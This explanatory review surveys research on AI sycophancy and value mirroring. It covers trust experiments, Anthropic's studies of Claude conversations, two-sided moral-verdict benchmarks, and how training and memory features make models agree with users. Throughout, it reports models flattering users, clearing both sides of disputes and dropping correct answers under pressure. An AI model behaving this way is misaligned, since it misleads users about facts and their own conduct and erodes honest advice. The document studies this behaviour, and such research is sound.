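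In the first study, 145 participants read statements on social issues from a conservative adviser and an open-minded one. Half believed both advisers were AI systems, and half believed both were people. Participants said which adviser was more like them, then imagined dilemmas in finance, healthcare and personnel decisions and rated how willing they would be to seek and adopt each adviser's advice. They preferred the adviser more like them, by about the same margin whether they believed the advisers were AI systems or people.

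Participants in that experiment judged similarity for themselves, but in the second experiment the researchers controlled it. They measured the values of 116 participants, then showed each one a chart comparing their profile with those of two advisers, only one of whom was a close match. This time the dilemmas included factual and value questions. On value questions, similarity mattered less when the advisers were AI systems than when they were people. On factual questions, that difference was not significant.

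Li and Xu suggest that value questions, unlike factual ones, prompt people to reflect that an AI has no real values. That would explain why the effect was weaker for value questions, but the experiment did not measure whether people had this thought. The evidence that question type made a difference was borderline for seeking advice (p = 0.053) and stronger for adopting it (p = 0.006).

Similarity still had a large effect with AI advisers. Participants favoured the like-minded adviser about as much on factual questions as on value questions, even though shared values are much weaker evidence that an adviser has the facts right.

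People may also separate an adviser's conclusions from the values behind them. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, showed 121 people eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a close friend's birthday or prepare for a work presentation. They used a values questionnaire to work out which option each participant's values favoured. Three AI advisers then replied:

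- One recommended the favoured option for reasons based on the participant's values.
- One recommended the favoured option for reasons based on the competing value.
- One recommended the other option for reasons based on the participant's values.

Participants most often said they would ask the adviser that shared their values but recommended a different decision. For someone who cared more about friendship than achievement, this adviser might recommend staying at home because lasting friendships require people not to overextend themselves. Participants chose it in 40 percent of cases, compared with 31 percent for the adviser that matched both their values and their decision and 29 percent for the one that matched only their decision.

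Park and colleagues conclude that people may want an alternative view grounded in their own values. A simpler explanation could also fit the results: people chose advisers for their recommendations, not their reasons. Two of the three advisers recommended the favoured option, so they split the choices of everyone who wanted that recommendation. Together they received 60 percent, divided almost evenly, so the difference in their reasons made no detectable difference. Only the third adviser recommended the other option. Adding a fourth that recommended it for reasons based on the competing value would have shown whether people wanted the shared reasons or just the other recommendation.

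The researchers also inferred the favoured option from the questionnaire instead of asking participants what they would do, so some may have preferred the "opposing" recommendation from the start. The experiment does show that people don't always choose an adviser that matches their measured values on every point. The preference for the dissenting adviser disappeared when participants picked advisers for new tasks without seeing what the advisers would say.

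### Like-minded or neutral?

Most of these experiments compare a system that shares the user's views with one that opposes them. But an assistant can also decline to take sides, and several studies suggest that users like this.

Andrew Hall of Stanford worked with Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer to put 30 political questions to 24 language models, then asked more than 10,000 Americans to judge the answers. Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-leaning slant in nearly all the models' answers to 18 of the questions. The researchers then instructed models to be neutral. On the death penalty, for example, a Google model gave strong arguments from both sides and noted that states remain divided. Users were more likely to trust neutrally worded answers and to consider using the model that gave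 them.

Hall gives more detail in a later essay, *AI's Political Architecture*. Republicans and Democrats each rated answers slanted toward their own party more highly than the other party's supporters did, which is the usual similarity effect. However, Republicans, Democrats and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to answers without a perceived slant. Hall concludes that Americans on the whole don't want an AI that echoes their politics.

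In the first of two experiments in *Artificial Ideologies* (2026), 483 participants talked to an AI assistant that either shared their views on politics, race or gender or presented itself as neutral. They judged the like-minded assistant to be significantly more objective than the neutral one. Conservatives responded especially strongly to shared views on politics and race, whereas liberals responded more to a match in Liu and Moore's first two experiments. It is therefore unclear which side is more susceptible.

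If people see answers they agree with as objective, some of their preference for "neutral" answers could be a preference for agreement. Someone who thinks the death penalty is plainly wrong may see an answer against it as a fair summary. This can't explain all the Stanford results, since even Democrats saw a left-leaning slant in three of the five major models that Hall describes. But it makes perceived neutrality a poor measure of actual balance.

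If a model's usual answers lean left, telling it to be neutral moves them closer to a Republican's views. A Republican who then trusts the model more could be responding to either neutrality or similarity. For a Democrat, the same instruction moves the answers further away. Hall reports that Democrats rated unslanted answers higher in quality, which is stronger evidence that people value neutrality for itself.

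*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing the two directly. The researchers took 200 questions on 20 divisive issues from Reddit posts and had GPT 5.4 write three answers to each: one for each side, and a balanced one with a short paragraph from both. Five models also gave their default answers. Then 7,434 Americans each stated their position on four issues and rated one randomly chosen answer on each, without knowing which model had written it or what instructions the model had received.

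People approved slightly more of answers that took their own side. Approval of balanced answers was less than 10 percent lower, and it differed by less than 5 percent on average between the two sides. Approval also correlated strongly with whether participants trusted the model and would use it. The researchers classified answers as balanced based on how they had them written, so readers' perceptions could not affect the label. However, participants were reading answers to someone else's question, and they might be less satisfied with a balanced answer if they had asked for support themselves.

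Taken together, the studies suggest that people can distrust an AI that opposes their views and still be nearly as happy with a balanced answer as with one that agrees with them. An experiment that compares only agreeing and opposing AIs will show a strong preference for agreement, but not how little satisfaction users would lose with a balanced answer. Balance also helps a developer whose users disagree with each other, because the same answer can satisfy both sides. Dolan (2026), in *News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints tend to earn the trust*, describes similar results for news chatbots, including among people who believe in conspiracy theories.

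People may also want different things from an adviser depending on the question. Balance seems suited to a question such as whether states should abolish the death penalty, while someone choosing between two jobs may want an adviser who shares their priorities. None of these experiments tests this difference properly, because Li and Xu varied the type of question but had no neutral adviser, and the studies of neutral answers used only contested political issues.

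### Effect sizes, self-reports and mediation

The size of the similarity effect depends heavily on how researchers measure it. In the hostage experiment, perceived similarity accounted for about 31 percent of the variation in trust. In Eder and colleagues' data, the participant's prior opinion and the chatbot's assigned side together accounted for only about 5 percent. Part of the gap probably arises because people who like an agent rate it highly on everything, including similarity. Measuring opinions before the conversation avoids this problem.

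Li and Xu report much larger effects for AI advisers, between 0.79 and 1.63 standard deviations. But each of their participants compared two advisers side by side without knowing their track records or qualifications, and so had little except the advisers' values to base a choice on. Eder and colleagues' participants talked with one chatbot and could judge its arguments. The smaller effect in that study is a better guide to what happens when a user has other information about an assistant, but it came from a single session of a few minutes. Shared opinions might matter more or less after months of use.

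Nearly all this evidence consists of ratings and stated intentions. People may say they trust a chatbot without relying on it, and the few behavioural results don't fully match the ratings. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026), participants who first saw a description of an AI's values relied on it 20.1 percent less on average than those who saw none. The reduction was smaller when the description showed the AI's values alongside the participant's own. Telling people that an AI has values may make them more cautious, and a questionnaire about a like-minded chatbot could easily miss this effect.

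The second experiment in *Artificial Ideologies* measured votes as well as ratings. After talking to a like-minded or neutral AI, 636 participants received a message from it arguing against their own position on a zoning proposal, then voted on the proposal. Liberals who received the recommendation were less likely to support the proposal, while conservatives' support did not change. This suggests that receiving an AI's advice can affect a vote, but it doesn't establish that the like-minded AI persuaded liberals better than the neutral one.

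Several of these studies try to explain why similarity raises trust by using mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one variable's effect passes through another. In the first experiment in *Artificial Ideologies*, the proposed explanation is that people see an AI that shares their views as more objective, and are therefore more willing to let it make decisions. Let a be the effect of shared views on perceived objectivity, and b the change in willingness that goes with a one-point rise in perceived objectivity when shared views are held constant. The indirect effect is a × b. The paper reports full mediation for this experiment, meaning that no effect of shared views on willingness remained once perceived objectivity was in the equation.

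Because the AI's views were randomly assigned, a can be read as the causal effect of those views on perceived objectivity. The link from perceived objectivity to willingness to hand over decisions, b, can't be read causally, because participants formed their own impressions of the AI's objectivity. Whatever led to those impressions may also have made them willing to hand over decisions. For example, someone who enjoyed the conversation might be more likely both to see the AI as objective and to rely on it. The order could also be reversed, since people who have already decided to rely on an AI might justify this by calling it objective. A full mediation result would look the same in all these cases.

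The ideological fit studies provide better evidence that perceived similarity raises trust because they varied similarity directly. However, a description that makes a chatbot seem similar may also make it seem friendlier or better informed. Shared politics may also affect behaviour without involving trust. In a survey and experiment described in *Artificial (Partisan) Intelligence?*, people were less likely to use an AI system when they thought its developer's politics differed from their own. Neither their trust in the system nor their beliefs about its accuracy explained the difference.

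## How far do AI systems mirror their users, and why?

Experiments with scripted users show that an assistant can fit its answers to the person asking, but they don't measure how often an assistant's values match the user's in ordinary use, where few people state their politics first. The largest study of real conversations comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) started with 700,000 conversations that people had with Claude in one week of February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which the answer depended more on judgment than on facts, such as requests for career advice.

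A Claude model then read each conversation and listed the values in it as short labels, such as "authenticity" or "efficiency". A user's value counted only if the user stated it, while the assistant's values could also be implicit in its advice. For example, if a user complained that their job didn't match their role and the assistant suggested they take the initiative to reshape it, that suggestion counted as "personal agency". Human reviewers found the labels accurate 98.8 percent of the time.

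Huang and colleagues counted a conversation as mirroring when Claude and the user expressed the same value. This happened in 20.1 percent of the conversations in which Claude supported the user's values. The rate was 15.3 percent when Claude reframed those values, meaning that it acknowledged a concern but suggested another way to look at it, and 1.2 percent when it strongly resisted them. Claude supported the user's values in about 43 percent of all conversations and resisted them in about 5 percent.

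The researchers leave open whether the mirroring is appropriate responsiveness or sycophancy. Some of it may be coincidence. Claude's answers showed "professionalism" in 22.9 percent of conversations and "clarity" in 16.6 percent, so they would sometimes match a user who asked for clarity by chance. But the count also misses similar values that have different labels. For example, Claude often responded to users who valued "competence" by expressing "accountability".

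Many matches may also have little to do with moral opinions. Users stated "authenticity" more often than any other value, most often in requests for marketing content, fiction and career materials. When Claude writes an authentic-sounding advertisement for someone who asked for one, Claude is following instructions. The study doesn't show how Claude would have answered someone with the opposite values, so it's unclear how much of the match comes from Claude adapting to the user.

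Anthropic's follow-up, *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, covers 309,815 conversations with three newer models in 20 languages. The Decoder dates the conversations to two weeks in May 2026. The study places each model on four scales, one of which runs from deference to caution. Sonnet 4.6 leaned towards deference by 0.14 standard deviations, and its distinctive behaviours included affirming users' ideas and mirroring their tone. Opus 4.7 leaned towards caution by 0.24 standard deviations and was more likely to challenge false assumptions. These differences are small compared with the variation between conversations. The researchers held users' values constant, so the scales describe a model's general manner, not how closely it follows a particular person.

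A third study, Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), measures sycophancy itself in about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automatic grader assessed whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged and gave praise in proportion to merit. It found sycophantic behaviour in 9 percent of the conversations, but in 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality. The rate was 18 percent when users pushed back and 9 percent when they didn't. In one common form of sycophancy, Claude agreed that the other person in a conflict was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account. The grader was also a Claude model and may have missed behaviour that a human reader would call sycophantic.

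### Moral reasons and moral verdicts

Simmons's 2023 work on moral mimicry showed that models could produce the moral language of either political side. But according to Jain and colleagues, the prompts gave the model a liberal or conservative persona. The work therefore shows that a model can mirror conservative users, but it doesn't show whether the model does so when a conservative merely asks it for advice.

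A more recent test looks at verdicts. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, present a benchmark, or standard set of tests, for sycophancy. For one of the tests, they used disputes from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were at fault in a quarrel. They selected posts whose narrators readers had cleared, then had GPT-4o retell each story from the other party's side. A model receives the two versions separately and must say only whether the narrator is at fault. For N disputes, its score is

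S = (1/N) Σ aᵢbᵢ

where aᵢ is 1 if the model clears the original narrator in dispute i, and bᵢ is 1 if it clears the other party. Each is 0 otherwise, so the score is the share of disputes in which the model clears both.

A reversal test for moral verdicts gives a model the same dispute from each side and checks whether it clears both narrators. Across 11 models and 1,591 disputes, the models did so 48 percent of the time on average. In one dispute, a teenager refuses to help a mother who had said "you know nothing", and the mother asks whether she was wrong to say it. GPT-4o cleared both of them, while a Gemini model cleared only the teenager. This test is better in one respect than comparing a model's verdicts with those of Reddit readers, because a model with unusual moral standards might often disagree with the readers but would still have to apply the same standards to both narrators.

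In May 2026, Klem and Peters ran the test on newer systems for *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026). Researchers usually reach a model through an API, a connection meant for software developers, while most people use a website or app. Klem and Peters gave 1,000 of the paired disputes to four systems through both kinds of access.

| System | Cleared both parties, developer connection | Cleared both parties, consumer website |
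|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.1% | 20.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.1% | 38.3% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20.4% | 44.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82.3% | 43.0% |

Three of the four systems backed both sides much more often on their public websites than through their APIs. DeepSeek did so more often through its API, so the difference isn't a general rule. Most studies of sycophancy use APIs and may therefore understate how much of it ordinary users encounter.

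Clearing both parties isn't always inconsistent, because a model might judge that nobody was at fault and the test doesn't offer that answer. Retelling a story can also make the person who behaved badly more sympathetic. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, altered the narration of 2,939 dilemmas from the same forum without changing the underlying conflict. Models changed their verdicts mostly in morally ambiguous cases. In some cases, models probably cleared both parties because of leniency or the way GPT-4o told the second story. But the stories can't explain the gap between the table's two columns, because each system received the same stories for both.

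Emotional detail also shifts models' verdicts in the user's favour. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compares seven models' verdicts on forum posts with and without emotional context. GPT-5 switched from blaming the user to clearing them at a rate of 40.6 percent, and in the opposite direction at a rate of 3.5 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate of switching in the user's favour, 27.7 percent, but never switched against the user. If the models were merely inconsistent, more of the changes should have gone against the user.

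### What has improved

Recent models do very well on some older tests. SycophancyEval, based on research published in 2023, includes probes of whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a sycophancy rate of zero on every type of probe, and GPT-5.4 nano's highest rate was 6.7 percent. The paper concludes that the test has become so easy that it no longer distinguishes between leading models.

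Scores on the two-sided test also seem to have improved. When accessed through the developer connection, three of Klem and Peters' four systems backed both parties in 11 to 22 percent of disputes, well below the earlier average of 48 percent. The consumer versions had improved less. The comparison with the earlier study is rough because the two studies tested different models on different numbers of disputes.

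Anthropic reports that Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship advice. Its researchers had the newer models continue real conversations in which earlier Claude models had been sycophantic. This is a demanding test because a model tends to stay consistent with what was said earlier in a conversation. Anthropic had added training scenarios based on the ways users push back, but it can't say how much of the improvement came from them because other parts of the training also changed.

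Tests of single replies can't detect every kind of sycophancy. *FIGS* (2026) points out that in longer conversations, sycophancy usually appears when a model weakens an earlier judgment under pressure.

Progress is hard to track partly because tests can count kindness as sycophancy. Besides the two-sided test, ELEPHANT has scores for validating the user's feelings, giving indirect advice and accepting the user's framing. *FIGS* shows that replies written to be cold can pass all three, although most of them fail the *FIGS* standard for appropriate validation. Klem and Peters found a related problem when they compared the automatic scorer with two human annotators. Among the answers on which the annotators agreed, they judged that 30.1 percent accepted the user's framing, while the scorer marked 51.8 percent as doing so. The two-sided test needs no such scorer, because the model's own verdicts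 determine the result.

### How training can produce agreement

The usual explanation for sycophancy is that preference training rewards agreement because raters prefer it. Raters compare pairs of answers and choose the one they prefer. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices by scoring each answer. The developer then trains the assistant to produce answers that score higher.

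Two early papers supported this account. Perez and colleagues (2022) gave models short biographies of users with stated beliefs, then asked questions on politics, philosophy and research on language technology. Some models' answers matched the user's views more than 90 percent of the time, and larger models did so more often. Sharma and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in several commercial assistants and examined the preferences behind it. People were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views, and people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

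Even a slight preference among raters can have a large effect. In the standard model of such comparisons, the probability that raters choose answer A over answer B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

where r is the score. Suppose two answers are equally good except that A agrees with the user, and raters choose A 55 percent of the time. The difference in scores is then ln(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.20.

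The developer usually combines the reward with a penalty, of strength β, for moving too far from the assistant's original behaviour. At the optimum, training multiplies the odds of the agreeing answer by e^(0.20/β). An assistant that began by agreeing half the time would agree 55 percent of the time if β were 1, as the raters do. It would agree about 88 percent of the time if β were 0.1, and about 98 percent if β were 0.05. The numbers are invented, and real training doesn't reach the exact optimum, but the example shows how a slight preference among raters can become a strong tendency in the assistant.

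A well-known failure fits this explanation. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, after public concern about sycophancy. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) cites it as an example of a problem that can go unnoticed until after release. OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had been limiting sycophancy. A thumbs-up often comes from a user whose opinion the answer has just confirmed. OpenAI also said that the memory feature could make sycophancy worse in some cases.

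But most of the agreement may begin before preference training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, traced three open models through their training. Each model first learned to predict text, then learned from examples of instructions and good responses, and then went through preference training. The researchers ran three sycophancy tests on the versions saved after each stage. After the example stage, sycophancy scores were already at least 92 percent of their level after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four.

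The test closest to value mirroring is the one from Perez and colleagues, which counts how often the model sides with the user's stated opinion:

| Model | After text prediction | After example responses | After preference training | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |

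With two possible answers, a model that ignored the user would match the user's opinion about half the time if users were evenly split. All three models matched well over half the time before assistant training. One plausible reason is that they learned from text full of people continuing a line of thought someone else began.

On this test, though, preference training still raised Tülu's score by 7.2 points. OLMo's largest rise, 11.7 points, came later, after training on problems with checkable answers. Raters' preference for agreement does not easily explain that rise, because this kind of training rewards correct solutions.

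Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy inside the models. They compared a model's internal activity when it agreed with the user to its activity when it gave the opposite answer. The difference defines a direction in that activity, and pushing the model along it made sycophantic answers more or less likely. They then measured how strongly each training dataset activated this direction. In all three models, the four highest-scoring datasets came from the example stage. They acknowledge that these scores suggest where the behaviour comes from but don't prove it.

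The models in this study have between 3 and 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), far fewer than leading commercial systems. Companies can also collect ratings from millions of users, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Example responses may come from older assistants that have already gone through preference training, so raters' preferences could enter the new model indirectly. Cheng and colleagues found that preference datasets reward social sycophancy. This is compatible with the study's finding, because raters can favour agreement even if training on their choices adds little to a model that already agrees most of the time.

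### Memory and personalisation

Training doesn't explain why the same model agrees more with a person when it has information about them. Jain and colleagues used two weeks of student chats to make this comparison directly. They asked five models about stories in which the narrator had behaved badly. When the models had no background on the user, the share of answers that gave no hint that the narrator was at fault ranged from 30 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 73 percent for GPT 4.1 Mini.

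The researchers then added either a student's full chat history or a short memory profile drawn from it. A profile raised the rate by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini. The full histories raised it by only 12, 2 and 4 points, respectively. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change with either, and Llama 4 Scout became more agreeable with the full history but not with the profile.

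A profile contains less information than the conversations it summarises, so its larger effect can't come only from knowledge of the user. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may matter more than the details about the user. If they are right, some models become more approving when told to personalise an answer. The researchers had to build their own memory feature, so commercial ones may work differently.

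Political mirroring depended instead on how accurately the model had inferred a student's politics, and adding a chat history made no significant difference by itself. Students rated, from 1 to 4, how well the explanations reflected their views. With each step up a five-step scale of the model's accuracy, these ratings rose by 0.20 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.12 for GPT 4.1 Mini. Explanations scored about a quarter to half a point higher when the model had inferred a student's politics very accurately than when it had inferred nothing.

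These effects are modest, and the students had mostly discussed coursework and practical matters. Jain and colleagues expect stronger mirroring over longer periods. An assistant that someone has used for a year to discuss the news, family and religion would have far more of that person's views to mirror, though no one in this study used the chatbot for that long.

### Commercial incentives and partisan chatbots

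Companies also make choices after training that affect how much an assistant agrees. Klem and Peters found that three of the four systems they tested were more sycophantic on consumer websites, and suggest that this may be because consumer products are instructed to be warm and supportive. They also cite evidence that training a model to be warmer can make it more sycophantic. Their experiment compares finished products, so it can't identify which feature was responsible.

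Yang and colleagues point to a conflict of interest in which developers tend to gain when sycophancy keeps people using a product, while users bear most of the risk of bad advice. A developer could build a sycophantic model without intending to, by keeping whichever version users rate highest or return to most often. The commercial incentive has a limit, because obvious flattery can drive users to complain, as it did with GPT-4o.

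Some companies seek agreement with a particular group instead of with each user. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes a test of seven chatbots from 2025, including two that conservative social media companies offer as alternatives to mainstream assistants. The researchers gave each chatbot two political quizzes, asked every question three times and used the most common answer.

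Arya, a chatbot from the social network Gab, gave conservative answers to almost every question. One quiz placed it in its most right-wing category, and when asked to rate the parties from 0 to 100, it gave Republicans 70 and Democrats 20. Most of the other chatbots rated both at 50 or declined. A conservative who uses Arya may feel that it shares their values, but the agreement is largely fixed, because the company chose Arya's politics and the user chose to use it. Arya's views weren't very stable, however, since it gave differing answers to 42.5 percent of the questions when the researchers repeated them.

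A conservative brand doesn't guarantee conservative answers. Truth Search, from Donald Trump's platform Truth Social, cited only a handful of outlets, all of them conservative, yet its quiz answers were left of centre. It runs on Perplexity, a general-purpose AI search engine, and the researchers found little sign that anyone had retrained the underlying system. A user who judged it by its brand and sources would have expected more conservative answers than it gave.

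A chatbot's owner can change its answers quickly. In July 2025, a user asked Elon Musk's chatbot Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it. The next day, a new version named low birth rates, a favourite concern of Musk's. On one of two political quizzes, Grok had moved to the right since earlier tests, but the other still classed it as an "establishment liberal". Someone who trusts a chatbot because it shares their politics is relying on its owner to keep it that way.

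## Does agreement fitted to the user raise trust?

A chatbot that sides with each user could gain extra trust from everyone, whereas one with a fixed opinion can gain it only from people who already hold that opinion. Researchers test this by instructing one chatbot to side with the user and comparing it with another that has different instructions. If the second chatbot opposes the user, a gap in trust could arise because people trust the agreeable chatbot more than usual or because they trust the opposing one less. Several recent experiments therefore include a chatbot that is balanced or has no special instructions.

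### Approval and disapproval of users' actions

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied agreement about people's own conduct. They first measured how often 11 language models approve of what users have done or plan to do. They used 11,587 prompts: 3,027 requests for personal advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the narrator to be in the wrong, and 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as lying about when one had sent some documents.

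On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. The comparisons with people appear to be in percentage points. On the advice requests, for example, people affirmed 39 percent of the actions, so a rate 48 points higher would be 87 percent. The models also sided with 51 percent of the forum narrators whom readers had blamed and endorsed 47 percent of the potentially harmful acts.

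These rates cover only replies in which a model clearly took a side. For the advice requests and the harmful acts, the researchers left out replies that neither explicitly affirmed nor explicitly rejected the action. That removed most replies, leaving the median model with 885 for the 3,027 advice requests. According to Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same paper, the tests took place between March and August 2025, so they don't cover the newer systems that did better on the two-sided test.

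The researchers then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants to see how people respond to such approval. In the first two, 1,605 people imagined being the narrator in one of four forum disputes where readers had blamed the narrator but GPT-4o had not. Each participant read a reply that either approved of the narrator's actions or sided with the forum's readers, then wrote a message to the other person in the dispute.

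People who read the approving reply felt more in the right, by about 2.0 points on a seven-point scale in one experiment and 1.5 in the other. They were also less willing to make amends. Half of their messages contained an apology or an admission of fault, compared with three quarters of the other group's.

### The live-chat experiment

In the third experiment, participants had to recall a conflict from their own lives that was very similar to one of four examples, such as excluding someone or getting involved in someone else's business. About half of the 1,713 recruits had no such conflict and could not take part. After an attention check, 800 people remained.

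Each participant discussed the conflict with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had secretly instructed one version of the model to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Participants could take the conversation in any direction, and learned only afterwards that the researchers had assigned the model's stance.

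They then rated the model on two trust scales, both running from 0 to 7:

- Performance trust is confidence in the model's ability. Participants rated how far it was dependable, capable, consistent and meticulous.
- Moral trust is confidence in its character. Participants rated how far it was moral, truthful, considerate and genuine, and whether it had integrity and goodwill.

The scales correspond roughly to the distinction between competence and benevolence. In the live chat, performance trust was 8 percent higher for the approving model than for the disapproving one, and moral trust was 9 percent higher. Participants' stated likelihood of using the model again for similar questions was 13 percent higher. The same pattern appeared in the experiments with imagined disputes:

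| Experiment | Participants | Gain in performance trust (0 to 7) | Gain in moral trust (0 to 7) | Gain in likelihood of reuse (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, tone of reply varied | 804 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Imagined dispute, stated source varied | 801 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Real dispute, live chat | 800 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.61 |

The trust gains in the live chat are modest. The 0.43-point increase for performance was a gain of 8 percent, so even the disapproving model scored above 5 out of 7. Judging by the confidence intervals, both trust effects are about 0.3 standard deviations. Eder and colleagues found a gap of about half a standard deviation between like-minded and opposed chatbots with fixed positions. The topics and measures differ, but these results don't suggest that fitted agreement earns more trust from an individual than fixed agreement does. This makes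 sense, because a user in a single conversation usually can't tell which kind they are getting.

In the second experiment, telling some participants that a person had written the reply raised moral trust by 1.09 points, more than approval did. Participants who believed that an AI had written it trusted it less, but its approval swayed their view of the dispute just as much.

### What the comparison leaves out

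In the live chat, neither the approving nor the disapproving version of the model judged the dispute. Each would have responded to the other person in the conflict the same way, so both would have failed a reversal test. Participants who had behaved well and were told otherwise had good reason to distrust the disapproving version, so part of the gap in trust may reflect sound judgment.

The imagined disputes are better evidence that approval can raise trust even when that trust isn't deserved. In those disputes, the disapproving reply matched the verdict of the forum's readers, yet participants trusted the approving reply more. But participants didn't know that verdict, and had only the two parties' conduct and a single reply to go on.

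All three experiments compare approval with disapproval, so they can't show whether an approving model earns more trust than a neutral one. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that people often took supposedly neutral replies as implicit approval. For example, someone who describes a quarrel may take a reply that raises no objection as a sign that they did nothing wrong.

### Adding the default assistant

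Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four personas of GPT-5.4-mini. One was told to put accuracy before agreement, correct mistakes and hold its position unless the user gave a good reason to change it. A mildly sycophantic persona led with agreement and raised concerns gently. A strongly sycophantic one was told never to say the user was wrong. The default persona received no extra instructions.

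Naveed and Fain first checked that the instructions worked. Their checks included the two-sided test of moral verdicts and a test in which a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer to a factual question.

| Persona | Cleared both parties | Factually correct after pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy-first | 19.4% | 81.9% |
| Default | 24.6% | 59.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 40.7% | 44.7% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 62.7% | 8.7% |

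The researchers then assigned each of 200 people to one persona. Participants discussed three proposals with it: stronger content moderation on social media, a standard four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. Afterwards they rated, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed that they had trusted the persona's information and reasoning.

Trust ratings averaged 3.73 for the accuracy-first persona and 4.26 for the default. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 0.52 points (95 percent confidence interval 0.25 to 0.78). Participants also found the accuracy-first persona less respectful and less satisfying than each of the other three. However, they did not trust either sycophantic persona significantly more than the default.

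If trust rose steadily with sycophancy, participants should have trusted the strongly sycophantic persona much more than the others. It cleared both parties of blame more than twice as often as the default and gave up nearly all its correct answers under pressure. But participants had little chance to see this behavior, because the policy questions had no agreed answer and discussions averaged only 3.4 exchanges.

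The study may also have found no difference because its sample was too small. With about 50 people per persona, it could easily have missed a gain of 0.2 points. The default already scored 4.26 on a five-point scale, which left little room for improvement.

The default assistant wasn't neutral either. On three sets of two-answer questions, its answer matched the user's stated view between 72 and 80 percent of the time, where an indifferent model would average 50 percent. The result therefore shows that making an already agreeable assistant more sycophantic may not raise trust, but it doesn't show what would happen if the assistant started out neutral.

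Agreement may not be the only reason participants trusted the accuracy-first persona less. Naveed and Fain point out that their instructions changed the tone as well as the amount of agreement, so they can't separate their effects. They told the accuracy-first persona to skip unnecessary praise, keep its answers short, and point out flaws even when nobody asked. They also told it to admit uncertainty, while they told the sycophantic personas to sound confident. Some participants may have trusted the accuracy-first persona less because it voiced more doubt.

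Another experiment also found that the default assistant resembled a deliberately agreeable one. Lee's (2026) Korean-language article *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* describes a study by Braden Hall and William Hart published in *Computers in Human Behavior*. The 438 participants each chose a romantic or other relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with a chatbot that validated their thinking, one that challenged it, or a popular model with its default settings.

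People liked the validating chatbot more, enjoyed the conversation more and were more eager to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, and they wrote longer, more developed replies. The ordinary model had much the same effect as the validating one on liking, enjoyment and the effort people put into their replies. Lee gives no effect sizes, and none of these outcomes measures trust, since someone can enjoy a conversation and want another without thinking the chatbot's advice is sound.

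### Political conversations and perceived bias

Political opinions provide a different test because they are usually about the world, not the user's own behaviour. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 participants, four political topics and four language models. They compared sycophantic chatbots, which validated participants' beliefs, with disagreeable ones, which challenged them. A control group talked to a chatbot about pets, according to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*.

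A short conversation with a sycophantic chatbot moved people's attitudes further from the middle of the scale and made people more certain of those attitudes. Disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effect on both measures. People who talked to a sycophantic chatbot also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. When given a choice, participants consistently preferred the sycophantic chatbots to the disagreeable ones.

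Participants saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. Yet the sycophantic chatbots presented facts one-sidedly, which Rathje and colleagues found drove the changes in extremity and certainty. People seem to have noticed bias mainly when it went against their own views. A person who thinks an adviser is impartial has one more reason to rely on it, although perceived bias and trust are different measures.

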